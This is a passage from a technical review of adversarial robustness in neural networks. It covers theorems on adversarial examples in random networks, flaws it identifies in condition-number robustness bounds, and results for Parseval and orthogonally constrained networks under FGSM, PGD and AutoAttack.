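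The proof even relies on the singular values not being small, the same property that preserves useful features in a deep network. An inactive ReLU unit removes a column from the next layer's matrix. Daniely and Schacham show that, with high probability, each matrix keeps its smallest singular value above some constant $c$ even after losing most of its columns. In a network with $t$ layers, the gradient then has length at least $c^t$ throughout a neighbourhood of $x$. Since the score at $x$ is small compared with the length of $x$, a small change to $x$ is enough to reach the decision boundary.

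Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink in width. Their theorem covers fixed depth and nearly any widths, provided that the narrowest layer isn't drastically narrower than the widest. The perturbation needed is again at most $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ times a constant that grows with depth. They explain that the gradient of a random network hardly changes around a typical input, so the network is nearly linear there and has the same weakness as a random linear function.

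Their theorem includes networks with square Gaussian matrices, whose singular values range from near 0 to about 2. Together with Daniely and Schacham's theorem, it shows that random weights lead to adversarial examples at the same order of distance whether the singular values are nearly equal or very uneven. But Bartlett and colleagues proved that when the number of layers grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so it has no adversarial examples of this kind and is also useless as a classifier.

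In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), Daniely and Mehalel mention two earlier results. Montanari and Wu had removed all conditions on width for fully connected networks, and Daniely had shown in 2025 that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but had not reached the shortest possible distance or given a way to find them. The 2026 theorem does both. For an input whose entries are at most 1 in size, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the output with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are well away from zero, the step is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of input values. This is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear function needs a perturbation of that order.

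The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network has a fixed number of convolutional layers that wrap around at the edges, then one fully connected layer with a single output.
- The weights are independent Gaussians on the standard scale for starting training.
- The number of channels doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next, never exceeds the number of positions in the image, and is always at least a constant times the logarithm of that number. This applies to the input as well, so an ordinary three-channel photograph qualifies only if the constant is small enough.
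- The activation is smooth, which excludes ReLU itself but admits smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too.

As an intermediate step, they prove that, with probability at least 0.99, all the singular values of a random convolutional layer lie between two positive constants that don't depend on the size of the image. These are the singular values of the layer's full linear operator, not of the reshaped kernel. For the proof, they split the operator by frequency, as Sedghi and colleagues do, and bound the singular values at each frequency.

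The main proof needs only the upper bound on the singular values. It combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The score at the input is at most some constant $s$. The gradient there has length at least some constant $g$. Within a distance $2s/g$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most $g/3$, so its length stays at least $2g/3$. Following the gradient for a distance of $2s/g$ therefore moves the score by at least $4s/3$, which is enough to carry it past zero. (A further argument shows that a single step also suffices.) The upper bound is used to prove the third fact, so it helps to show that an attack succeeds, whereas in the certificate it limits what an attacker can do. The two results are consistent because the certificate guarantees a radius proportional to the margin, and the margin is small in a random network.

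A simpler proof would use the lower bound. Daniely and Mehalel explain that if the slope of the activation never fell below a positive constant, the lower bound alone would keep the gradient from vanishing anywhere, and the result would follow immediately. Smooth versions of ReLU that are flat for negative inputs don't meet that condition, so covering them takes a longer proof.

All of these theorems describe networks before training. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether a randomly initialized network remains nearly linear around its inputs after training. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of 2 to 8 layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled every image to length 28 so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d = 1$. For most of 1,000 sampled images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, which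 is somewhat further than the random-network distance of about 1 but a small fraction of the image's length. They did not constrain the singular values of these networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with orthogonal weights would have moved the boundary further out.

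## The argument from the condition number

Spectral norms limit how far a perturbation can move a network's output in absolute terms. A second argument compares that movement with the size of the output, using the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Singh and colleagues made the argument for a single layer in 2018, and others have since extended it to whole networks. The single-layer bound is correct for square invertible matrices. The extension is false as stated, and even in the most favourable case it never guarantees a larger safe radius than the spectral norms do. A weaker claim is still true: well-conditioned weights stop a layer from shrinking some features far more than others.

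### The bound for a single matrix

Let $y = Wx$, and let a perturbation $\delta x$ change the output by $\delta y = W\,\delta x$. The change has length at most $\sigma_{\max}\|\delta x\|$. If $W$ sends no direction to zero, the output has length at least $\sigma_{\min}\|x\|$. Dividing the one by the other gives

$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \le \kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}, \qquad \kappa(W) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

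With a condition number of 10, a 1% change to the input can change the output by at most 10%. The matrix diag(1, 0.1) reaches this limit. It sends the input $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.1)$ but leaves the perturbation $(0.01, 0)$ unchanged, so the perturbation is now 10% of the output's size. The relative change grows because the matrix shrinks the signal, which a bound on the spectral norm does not rule out.

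Numerical analysts use the condition number mostly for linear systems $Ax = b$, where it limits how much an error in $b$ can change the solution $x$. Singh and colleagues derive the same inequality by rewriting the layer as such a system, $W^{-1}b_1 = x$ with $b_1 = Wx$ as the unknown, and using the fact that a matrix and its inverse have the same condition number. This requires $W$ to be invertible, and therefore square, but they apply the result to layers of every shape. Of the three matrices in the fully connected network they trained on MNIST, only the middle one, which is 256 × 256, is square.

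The inequality also leaves out the bias. A layer's output is $p = Wx + b$, but the bound covers only $p - b$. In the published workshop version, Sinha and Singh write out this subtraction but otherwise repeat the derivation. The omission matters when the bias nearly cancels $Wx$. For example, a layer with a single weight of 1 and a bias of −0.99 turns an input of 1 into 0.01. Increasing the input by 1% doubles the output, even though the condition number is 1.

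### From one matrix to a network

Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, defined a condition number for the whole network. They wanted a relative measure of sensitivity because models and data can take arbitrarily large or small values. For a function $f$ and an input $x$, they take the ratio

$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}\bigg/\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}$$

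and let $\mathrm{cond}(f;x)$ be its largest value in the limit of small perturbations. The network's condition number, $\mathrm{cond}(f)$, is the largest value of $\mathrm{cond}(f;x)$ over all inputs. Their Proposition 1 states that a network with layers $z_{i+1} = \sigma_i(W_i z_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ here denotes the activation function, satisfies

$$\mathrm{cond}(f) \le \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L} \sup_{x}\,\mathrm{cond}(\sigma_i;x)\Big)\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{cond}(W_i)\Big).$$

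The product comes from tracking a relative change through the layers, just as the product of spectral norms comes from tracking an absolute change. When every weight matrix has a condition number of 1, only the activation factors remain. Savostianova and colleagues conclude that orthogonal weights make a network more robust. They add that any matrix with equal singular values is just as well conditioned, whatever the common value.

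Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, reuse the product bound to justify a penalty on the condition number. Both groups work on compressed networks, whose layers store a large matrix as a product $W = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $S$ is a small square matrix. The non-zero singular values of $W$ are therefore those of $S$. Both groups compute the condition number by dividing by the smallest non-zero singular value, so it is finite for a low-rank matrix.

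Multiplying the factors is sound. The trouble lies in the factors themselves, both for the weight matrices and for the activations.

### Directions that a layer sends to zero

The one-row matrix $W = [1\ \ 0]$ returns the first coordinate of its input and drops the second. Its only singular value is 1, so its condition number is 1, and the bound would limit a 1% change in the input to a 1% change in the output. But at $x = (0.01, 1)$ the output is 0.01, and adding 0.01 to the first coordinate changes the input by 1% of its length and doubles the output. As the first coordinate of $x$ approaches zero, the ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input grows without limit. Proposition 1 therefore fails for a network consisting of this matrix and one leaky ReLU, because the condition number on the left is infinite and the product on the right is 1.

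The derivation fails at the step $\|Wx\| \ge \sigma_{\min}\|x\|$, because most of this $x$ lies in the null space, the set of directions that $W$ sends to zero. *Matrix condition number and SVD*, a set of university course notes, gives the exact ratio for multiplication by a matrix at a given input, $\|W\|\,\|x\|/\|Wx\|$. Its largest value over all inputs is $\|W\|\,\|W^{-1}\|$ if $W$ is invertible. If $W$ is square but not invertible, the ratio is infinite at some inputs.

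Requiring full rank does not exclude the counterexample, since $[1\ \ 0]$ has full rank. Every layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space, and an image classifier that turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores must have such a layer. So if the inputs to that layer can take any value, the bound does not apply to any ordinary image classifier. Compression adds null spaces to layers that might not have had them.

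There is a repair, at a price. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $x$ and the row space of $W$, which is the set of directions perpendicular to the null space. Then $\|Wx\| \ge \sigma_{\min}\cos\varphi\,\|x\|$, with $\sigma_{\min}$ now the smallest non-zero singular value, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \le \frac{\kappa(W)}{\cos\varphi}\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

In the example $\cos\varphi$ is about 0.01, which accounts for the missing factor of 100. For most inputs $1/\cos\varphi$ is much smaller. If $x$ bears no special relation to a matrix that reduces 784 values to 256, it is typically about $\sqrt{784/256} = 1.75$. Training may turn the row space towards the data and bring $1/\cos\varphi$ closer to 1. The corrected bound holds for a perturbation in any direction, because only the length of the original output needs a lower limit. The original bound can therefore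 be roughly right on real images, but this depends on the angle $\varphi$, which the condition number does not measure.

### Activations and biases

Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope. Savostianova and colleagues give it a factor of 1. This is correct for a single number, because a 1% change in the input changes the output by 1%. But a layer applies the function to a whole vector, whose entries can shrink by different amounts.

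With a slope of 0.01, leaky ReLU turns $x = (-1, 0.001)$ into $(-0.01, 0.001)$. Adding 0.001 to the second entry of $x$ changes the input by 0.1% of its length. The output also changes by 0.001, but its length is only about 0.01, so its relative change is nearly 10%. The ratio of the output's relative change to the input's is 99.5, not 1.

For an activation with a slope of $\alpha$, the correct factor is $1/\alpha$, because the function never lengthens a change and never shrinks a vector to less than $\alpha$ times its original length. For ten activations with a slope of 0.01, these factors multiply to $10^{20}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. A factor of 1 would be right if an attacker had to change each entry in proportion to its size, but the product bound allows perturbations in any direction. Even an attacker restricted this way at the first layer would escape the restriction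 at the next, because the matrix in between mixes the entries.

There is no finite limit on how much ReLU can amplify a relative change. It turns $(-1, 0.001)$ into $(0, 0.001)$, so adding 0.001 to the second entry changes the input by about 0.1% but doubles the output, a ratio of about 1,000. The ratio grows without bound as the positive entry shrinks. Savostianova and colleagues leave ReLU out of their list of suitable activations. Schotthöfer and colleagues assume only that the activations are Lipschitz continuous, which ReLU is, and refer to the earlier paper for the factors. The typical case is again milder than the worst one. If the positive entries of a vector account for half of its squared length, ReLU multiplies a small relative change by at most about $\sqrt2$.

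For the sigmoid function, the bound that Savostianova and colleagues give grows with the size of the function's inputs, which depends on the scale of the weights. The activation factor is therefore sensitive to that scale, even though the condition number is not.

Schotthöfer and colleagues leave out biases on the ground that one can fold them into the weights, by adding a coordinate that always equals 1. The function stays the same, but the condition number that matters is now that of the enlarged matrix. Folding a bias of 100 into a layer with a single weight of 1 gives

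$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose condition number is about 10,000. A penalty that sees only the original weight would register a perfect 1. (The extra coordinate also pads the length of the output, which can hide the kind of cancellation in the −0.99 example.)

### When scale matters

The matrix diag(10, 10) magnifies the signal and every perturbation tenfold. Whether this affects a classifier depends on what comes after the matrix.

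Rescaling a layer's weights doesn't affect the robustness of a network that has no biases and uses ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies every score by ten, so the highest score stays the highest and the decision boundary doesn't move. For such networks, a relative measure such as the condition number is a better choice than the spectral norm alone, which would grow tenfold, wrongly suggesting that the rescaled network is ten times more sensitive. The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant also stays the same, because both grow tenfold.

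Scale does matter when the network has biases. Suppose a network gives one class when $sx - 0.5$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The condition number is 1 for both $s = 1$ and $s = 10$. For $s = 1$ the boundary lies at 0.5, which is 0.5 away from both the input 0 and the input 1. For $s = 10$ the boundary moves to 0.05. The input 1 is now 0.95 away from it, but a change a tenth as large as before is enough to move the input 0 to the boundary. Scale also matters in residual networks, where scaling up one branch increases its contribution relative to the other, and with activations such as tanh that flatten out for large inputs.

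This freedom makes comparisons between trained networks hard to interpret, because condition number and scale can change together. Schotthöfer and colleagues show the singular values of the reshaped kernel from one layer of VGG16, a convolutional network, after ordinary training and after low-rank training.

| Training | Singular values kept | Largest | Smallest kept | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
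| Ordinary | 128 | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.97 |
| Low-rank | 64 | 2.78 | 0.82 | 3.38 |

They attribute the low-rank network's lower accuracy under attack to its worse conditioning. But the largest singular value of this layer also rose by half, which by itself would be expected to lower robustness unless the margin grew to match. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### From relative change to a changed answer

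The product bound limits the change in the score vector relative to its length, but a classifier's answer depends on the differences between scores. A network can therefore have a tiny relative sensitivity and no extra robustness. Suppose a two-class network gives the scores $(1, -1)$. Making them equal takes a change of length $\sqrt2$, which is 100% of the vector's length. Adding 1,000 to both scores through the biases of the last layer gives $(1001, 999)$. This changes neither the network's answers nor the perturbation needed to flip them, but the required change in the score vector is now only 0.1% of its length.

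Savostianova and colleagues remark that one can restate the standard Lipschitz certificates in terms of the condition number. The restatement needs the margin as well. If $C$ is a valid bound on the network's relative sensitivity, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the score vector $F(x)$ by at most $C\,\|F(x)\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. With $M$ for the margin, the answer is safe as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,C}\cdot\frac{\|x\|}{\|F(x)\|}.$$

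Even under the conditions that favour it most, the radius from the condition number is never larger than the radius $M/(\sqrt2 K)$ from the previous argument, where $K$ is the product of the spectral norms. Those conditions are no biases, matrices that send no direction to zero, and MaxMin activations, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a true factor of 1. Let $m$ be the product of the layers' smallest singular values. Then $C = K/m$, and $\|F(x)\| \ge m\|x\|$ because the network multiplies the length of $x$ by at least $m$. Hence $C\,\|F(x)\|/\|x\| \ge K$, so the radius from the condition number is at most $M/(\sqrt2 K)$.

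The gap can be wide, as in a network of ten diag(1, 0.5) layers with no activations between them, where $K = 1$ and $C = 1{,}024$. If the two outputs are class scores, the input $(1, 0)$ has a margin of 1. The spectral norms guarantee a radius of 0.71 there, and the condition number guarantees 0.0007. At $(0, 1)$, which every layer shrinks as much as possible, both methods give 0.0007. The methods differ at $(1, 0)$ because the condition-number guarantee is in effect based on this worst case at every input, whereas the margin depends on how much the layers actually shrink the given input.

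### The theorem of Feng and colleagues

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, take up the argument for pruned networks, in which most weights are zero. They start from the relative-change bound for $y = Wx$ and derive, as their Theorem 3.4,

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W),$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, near a given input, of the difference between the predicted class's score and another class's score. They interpret the theorem as follows. Pruning makes $\|W\|$ small, which raises the left side and forces the condition number up, so a heavily pruned network becomes fragile even though small weights also limit its Lipschitz constant.

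For a single layer the inequality is true, but it holds for every matrix and so does not constrain the condition number. A perturbation $\delta x$ changes the score vector by at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta x\|$, and the difference of two scores by at most $\sqrt2$ times that. Hence $L \le \sqrt2\,\|W\|$, so the left side of the inequality is at most about 0.71, while the condition number is always at least 1.

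The interpretation depends on holding $\|\delta y\|/\|\delta x\|$ constant while $\|W\|$ shrinks, which Feng and colleagues assume "without loss of generality". That ratio cannot exceed $\|W\|$, so it must eventually fall. Halving every weight in the matrix halves both $L$ and $\|W\|$, so the condition number does not change. Pruning can raise condition numbers, as Feng and colleagues measured in trained networks, but their theorem does not explain why.

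The inequality can be false if $W$ is one layer of a deeper network. For example, if $W$ is the identity matrix diag(1, 1) and is followed by diag(100, 100), then $L$ is about 141, $W$ has a norm and a condition number of 1, and the inequality becomes $71 \le 1$.

The penalty that Feng and colleagues call a condition number constraint has a similar gap. It sums $\log(\tau + \|W_l\|_F^2)$ over the layers, where $\tau$ is a small constant and $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values of layer $l$. They argue that $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is at least the square of the largest singular value, so keeping it small keeps the condition number from growing too large. But the penalty also falls when the smallest singular value shrinks. For example, $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is 2 for diag(1, 1) and 1.01 for diag(1, 0.1), so the penalty is lower for the second matrix, even though its condition number is ten times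 as high. The constraint penalizes the size of the weights, and any gain in robustness could come from smaller spectral norms.

### Conditioning and lost features

For a square invertible matrix, the relative-change bound has a lower half too, which Feng and colleagues also state:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa(W)}\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|} \le \frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \le \kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

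When the condition number is 1, the two halves coincide and every perturbation keeps its original relative size. The layer can neither make a perturbation relatively larger by shrinking the signal nor filter it out. An uneven layer can do either. At $x = (0, 1)$, diag(1, 0.1) turned a 1% perturbation into a 10% one. At $x = (1, 0)$, it reduces the perturbation $(0, 0.01)$ from 1% to 0.1%. A low condition number limits both effects, the same trade-off that the diag(1, 0.5) layers showed for the margin.

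Applying the same reasoning to two unit input directions $a$ and $b$ gives $\|Wa\| \le \kappa(W)\,\|Wb\|$. A well-conditioned layer cannot shrink one feature much more than another, so a feature that distinguishes the classes remains detectable by later layers. The bound holds at any scale of $W$, and for both tall and square matrices of full rank.

To show what can happen without such protection, Singh and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a zero a distance of 20 along the direction that a layer's weight matrix shrinks most. (No MNIST image is longer than 28.) The result looked clearly different, yet an ordinary fully connected network still classified it as a zero with a confidence of 0.999. In a network trained with a penalty towards orthogonal weights, the confidence fell to 0.105. When the pixel values were clipped to the valid range, the confidence was 0.916 in the ordinary network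 and 0.454 in the penalised one. The ordinary network's error is the reverse of a standard adversarial example, because a large change to the image barely affects the answer. These figures come from one image, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

Null spaces limit this protection too. Singh and colleagues attacked a fully connected network whose first matrix reduces 784 pixel values to 256, so at least 528 perpendicular input directions have no effect on the output, however well conditioned the matrix is. Equal singular values preserve only the features in the row space, and training still has to produce a row space that contains the useful ones.

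## Attacks on networks trained towards orthogonal weights

Training a network towards orthogonal weights often raises its accuracy under weak attacks, by 26 percentage points in one experiment. The evidence from strong attacks is much less favourable. One network with an orthogonal final layer classified 79% of test images correctly under PGD and none under AutoAttack. When its designers combined the layer with adversarial training, the gain under AutoAttack was about one point. Many of the experiments also changed the scale of the weights or the training loss, so they cannot isolate the effect of equal singular values.

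### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues trained Parseval networks by following each ordinary gradient step with a second update to every hidden layer:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,WW^\top W.$$

The second update keeps the matrix's singular directions and changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $(1+\beta)\sigma - \beta\sigma^3$, so values below 1 grow and values above 1 shrink. With $\beta = 1/2$, it would be the Björck–Bowie step that Anil and colleagues used. Cisse and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.0003$ for CIFAR-10. At that setting, each update moves a singular value near 1 only 0.06% of the remaining distance to 1, so halving the distance takes about 1,150 updates, or three passes through the training images.

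The final layer is not trained towards orthogonal weights. It uses weight decay instead, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, so the scale of the class scores can still change.

A second constraint applies to residual layers. In a Parseval network, each block outputs a weighted average of its input and its branch's output, because simply adding the two can double the Lipschitz constant. The weights are learned, and after each gradient step Cisse and colleagues move them to the nearest pair of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.4). If the branch is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole block.

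In a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on CIFAR-10, the update concentrated the singular values of the first and fourth layers tightly around 1. Ordinary training gave nearly as many small values as large ones without weight decay, and many values close to zero with it, especially in the higher layers. Cisse and colleagues report similar histograms for convolutional networks, but these show the singular values of the reshaped kernel, so those of the full convolution operator may still be uneven.

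They then attacked 28-layer wide residual networks with FGSM. They measured the size of a perturbation $\delta$ by the signal-to-noise ratio $20\log_{10}(\|x\|/\|\delta\|)$, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent and the length of the perturbation as a share of the image's length.

| Training | Clean | 0.3% (ratio 50) | 0.6% (ratio 45) | 1% (ratio 40) | 2.2% (ratio 33) |
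|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| Orthogonality alone | 95.82 | 91.85 | 88.56 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
| Both constraints | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| Adversarial training | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| Adversarial training, orthogonality alone | 95.59 | 92.31 | 90.00 | 87.02 | 85.23 |
| Adversarial training, both constraints | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |

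Without adversarial training, orthogonality alone gains about two points at the three weaker noise levels but loses almost six at the strongest. Adding the weighted averages turns that loss into a gain of 1.9 points over the ordinary network. The averages scale down the branches, which lowers the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but they don't change the singular values of any weight matrix. So at the strongest noise, the gain appears only when the constraint on the spectrum is combined with one on scale.

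CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, shows the same pattern with larger gains. At a ratio of 40, accuracy rises from 44.62% to 49.97% with orthogonality alone and to 55.41% with both constraints. At a ratio of 33, it falls from 34.49% to 32.99% with orthogonality alone but rises to 41.19% with both. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, the accuracy of both variants under attack stays within about 1.2 points of the ordinary network's.

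Adversarial training has a far larger effect at the strongest noise, where it adds 17.7 points on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, adding one or both constraints changes the result by less than half a point. On CIFAR-100, adding both constraints to adversarial training lowers accuracy at that noise level from 51.78% to 39.56%. But at the weakest noise, the Parseval network without adversarial training is more accurate than the ordinary network with it on both datasets. Cisse and colleagues suggest that their constraints protect against examples very close to each image, while adversarial training helps against examples further away.

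All these budgets are small. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, a ratio of 33 means shifting each value by about 3 steps on the 0–255 scale, while later tests commonly use 8. Cisse and colleagues normalise their images before training, and if they measured the ratio on the normalised images, the shift is about half as large. FGSM is also so weak here that the undefended network still classifies 67% of the images correctly.

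The figures for adversarial training need the same caution, because Cisse and colleagues used a one-step attack for both training and testing. Networks trained on FGSM examples can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which they stay accurate on clean images while their accuracy under strong attacks drops to nearly zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM-trained networks of the same type and size on CIFAR-10 reach 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2 steps and 61.6% at 4, but 0% at 8. One-step training can therefore give real robustness at budgets as small as those in the Parseval experiment, though accuracy under strong attacks is probably lower than the 84.87% in the table.

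The experiment leaves open the main question of this line of work, which is whether equal singular values themselves improve resistance to adversarial examples. The Parseval constraints aim to bring the spectral norm of each hidden layer down to 1 or less, whereas Sedghi and colleagues measured 2.5 to 2.8 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Cisse and colleagues did not train a network with the same cap and unequal singular values, so the gains could come from the cap alone. They also give one figure per setting, with no spread across training runs, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

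### How many dimensions the activations use

Cisse and colleagues also measured how flat spectra affect the activations inside the fully connected network. For each layer, they counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the activations across all CIFAR-10 images. The table gives this count as a percentage of the layer's 2,048 dimensions.

| Hidden layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Parseval |
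|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 89.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56.0 |

By the third layer, the ordinary network has compressed the images into about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes. The Parseval network still uses more than a thousand in its last hidden layer. One would expect this from matrices that do not shrink any direction in their row space, and it fits the argument that equal singular values keep features from fading. For images of a single class, the share of dimensions the Parseval network uses in the fourth layer drops to 19.3%, so the network compresses each class relative to the whole dataset.

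Adversarial training, however, leaves the activations in as few dimensions as ordinary training does. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected Parseval network and its adversarially trained counterpart were about equally robust under FGSM, so spreading the activations over many dimensions isn't necessary for that level of robustness. Cisse and colleagues remark that the two methods apparently work in different ways. Adversarial training may help by discarding directions that carry no information about the class, so that an attacker can't use them.

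### Condition numbers and FGSM on MNIST

Singh and colleagues aimed at the condition number directly. They add a penalty for each layer, printed as

$$L_{\mathrm{cond}} = \lambda\,(W^\top W - I),$$

where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix after $\ell_2$ normalisation. (This is a matrix, and training needs a single number to minimise, so they presumably use the sum of its squared entries.) If the normalisation gives each column length 1, the penalty measures only the angles between columns. The matrix diag(1, 0.1) would then incur no penalty despite its condition number of 10, because normalising its columns turns it into the identity. The penalty would also leave the scale of the weights free.

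They set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, with larger values where the condition number was higher. They chose these values using condition numbers and validation accuracy, not accuracy under attack, which removes one common source of bias. Their network A has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the table gives its accuracy on MNIST as a fraction. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the adversarial training uses FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

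| | Ordinary | Penalty | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.966 |
| FGSM, 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.385 | 0.921 | 0.974 |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.873 | 0.979 |
| Largest condition number of any layer | 17.6 | 3.7 | 121.8 | 23.5 |

The penalty doubles accuracy at an attack budget of 0.2 but has almost no effect at 0.3. The failure at 0.3 is firm evidence, because a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable. A network can still misclassify 97% of images under a one-step attack when all its layers have condition numbers of 3.7 or less.

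Adversarial training seems to count against the hypothesis, since it raises the largest condition number sevenfold and also raises accuracy at a budget of 0.3 from 0.024 to 0.873. Singh and colleagues' fully connected network B shows the same pattern. The penalty lowers its largest condition number from 996 to 251 and raises accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 0.073 to 0.160. Adversarial training raises the condition number to 1,192 and accuracy to 0.336.

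But these networks were trained on FGSM examples and then tested with FGSM, so their scores may overstate their robustness. Xu, Li and Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained a network on FGSM examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, it scored 96.34% under FGSM, higher than its 91.94% on clean images, but 0% under fifty steps of PGD. Singh and colleagues' figures therefore cannot establish that high condition numbers are compatible with robustness.

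A clearer problem is that accuracy in the last column of the table rises from 0.966 to 0.979 as the budget grows from 0.1 to 0.3. True accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker allowed to move each pixel by 0.3 can also use any smaller perturbation. FGSM must be missing adversarial examples at 0.3 that it found at 0.1.

Gradient masking or label leaking could produce the rise. In gradient masking, the loss stops rising or turns down partway along the FGSM step, so a longer step overshoots nearby adversarial examples. Label leaking can occur because FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A network trained on such images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, and a larger budget makes this easier. Adversarial training without the penalty shows no such rise, so the penalty caused the rise or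 at least made it visible. The apparent gain at 0.3, from 0.873 to 0.979, is therefore poor evidence of extra robustness.

Without adversarial training, the gain is more credible, though small. Singh and colleagues also used the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several small FGSM steps and clips the result to the budget. At a budget of 0.1, BIM reduced accuracy to 0.205 in the ordinary network A and 0.464 in the penalised one, a difference of 26 points. At 0.15, the accuracies were 0.007 and 0.032. BIM found many more adversarial examples than FGSM in both networks, as expected when gradients are informative.

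Interpolating between the published figures gives the budget at which each attack reduces accuracy to 50%. For FGSM, this is about 0.147 against the ordinary network and 0.180 against the penalised one. For BIM, it is about 0.077 and 0.096. Both attacks therefore need a budget 20–25% larger against the penalised network. Because accuracy falls steeply over part of the range of budgets, this increase can look like a dramatic improvement at one budget and no improvement at another.

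A black-box test supports the same interpretation. Singh and colleagues trained a substitute network on 150 test images plus synthetic images labelled by network A, then computed adversarial examples on the substitute. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.826 to 0.875 on MNIST and from 0.351 to 0.432 on Fashion-MNIST. These examples do not depend on the defended network's gradients, so gradient masking in that network cannot explain the gain. However, transferred examples are a weak attack, as accuracy on MNIST was high even without the penalty.

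(In a further test, Singh and colleagues added a random shift before the FGSM step. They give the size of this shift as 0.5, which exceeds every budget they used. Their results fit 0.05 instead. At a total budget of 0.05, accuracy is almost the same as on clean images, as it should be if the random shift uses up the whole budget.)

Even the credible part of the gain can't be attributed to the condition number alone, because the penalty may also have changed the spectral norms, which the paper doesn't tabulate. BIM took at most nine steps, and the paper gives only a single figure for each accuracy. In the paper's description of the white-box attacks, the attacker trains a model with the same architecture and data and generates examples from that model. If Singh and colleagues did this, their white-box scores are transfer scores and overstate robustness.

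### An orthogonal final layer under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues imposed orthogonality only on the final layer, which turns a vector of features $f(x)$ into class scores $W^\top f(x)$. They constructed $W$ before training and kept it fixed. Starting from a single number, they repeatedly doubled the size of the matrix by arranging four copies of it in a square and reversing the sign of the top-right copy. For example, the number 1 becomes a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). They stopped when the matrix had one row per feature, then kept one column per class. All entries of $W$ have the same magnitude. Its columns are at right angles and each has length $s = 10$, so every singular value is 10. They trained the rest of the network to minimise the squared distance between each image's features and the column for its class.

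They tested this layer on CIFAR-10 in a 32-layer residual network, trained either on clean images alone or with adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary training | Orthogonal layer, clean images only | PGD adversarial training | Orthogonal layer, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.27 | 92.62 | 79.42 | 80.43 |
| PGD, 20 steps, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.00 | 78.68 | 48.44 | 48.83 |
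| AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.99 | 44.15 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 54.67 | 54.59 |
| AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 53.31 | 53.48 |

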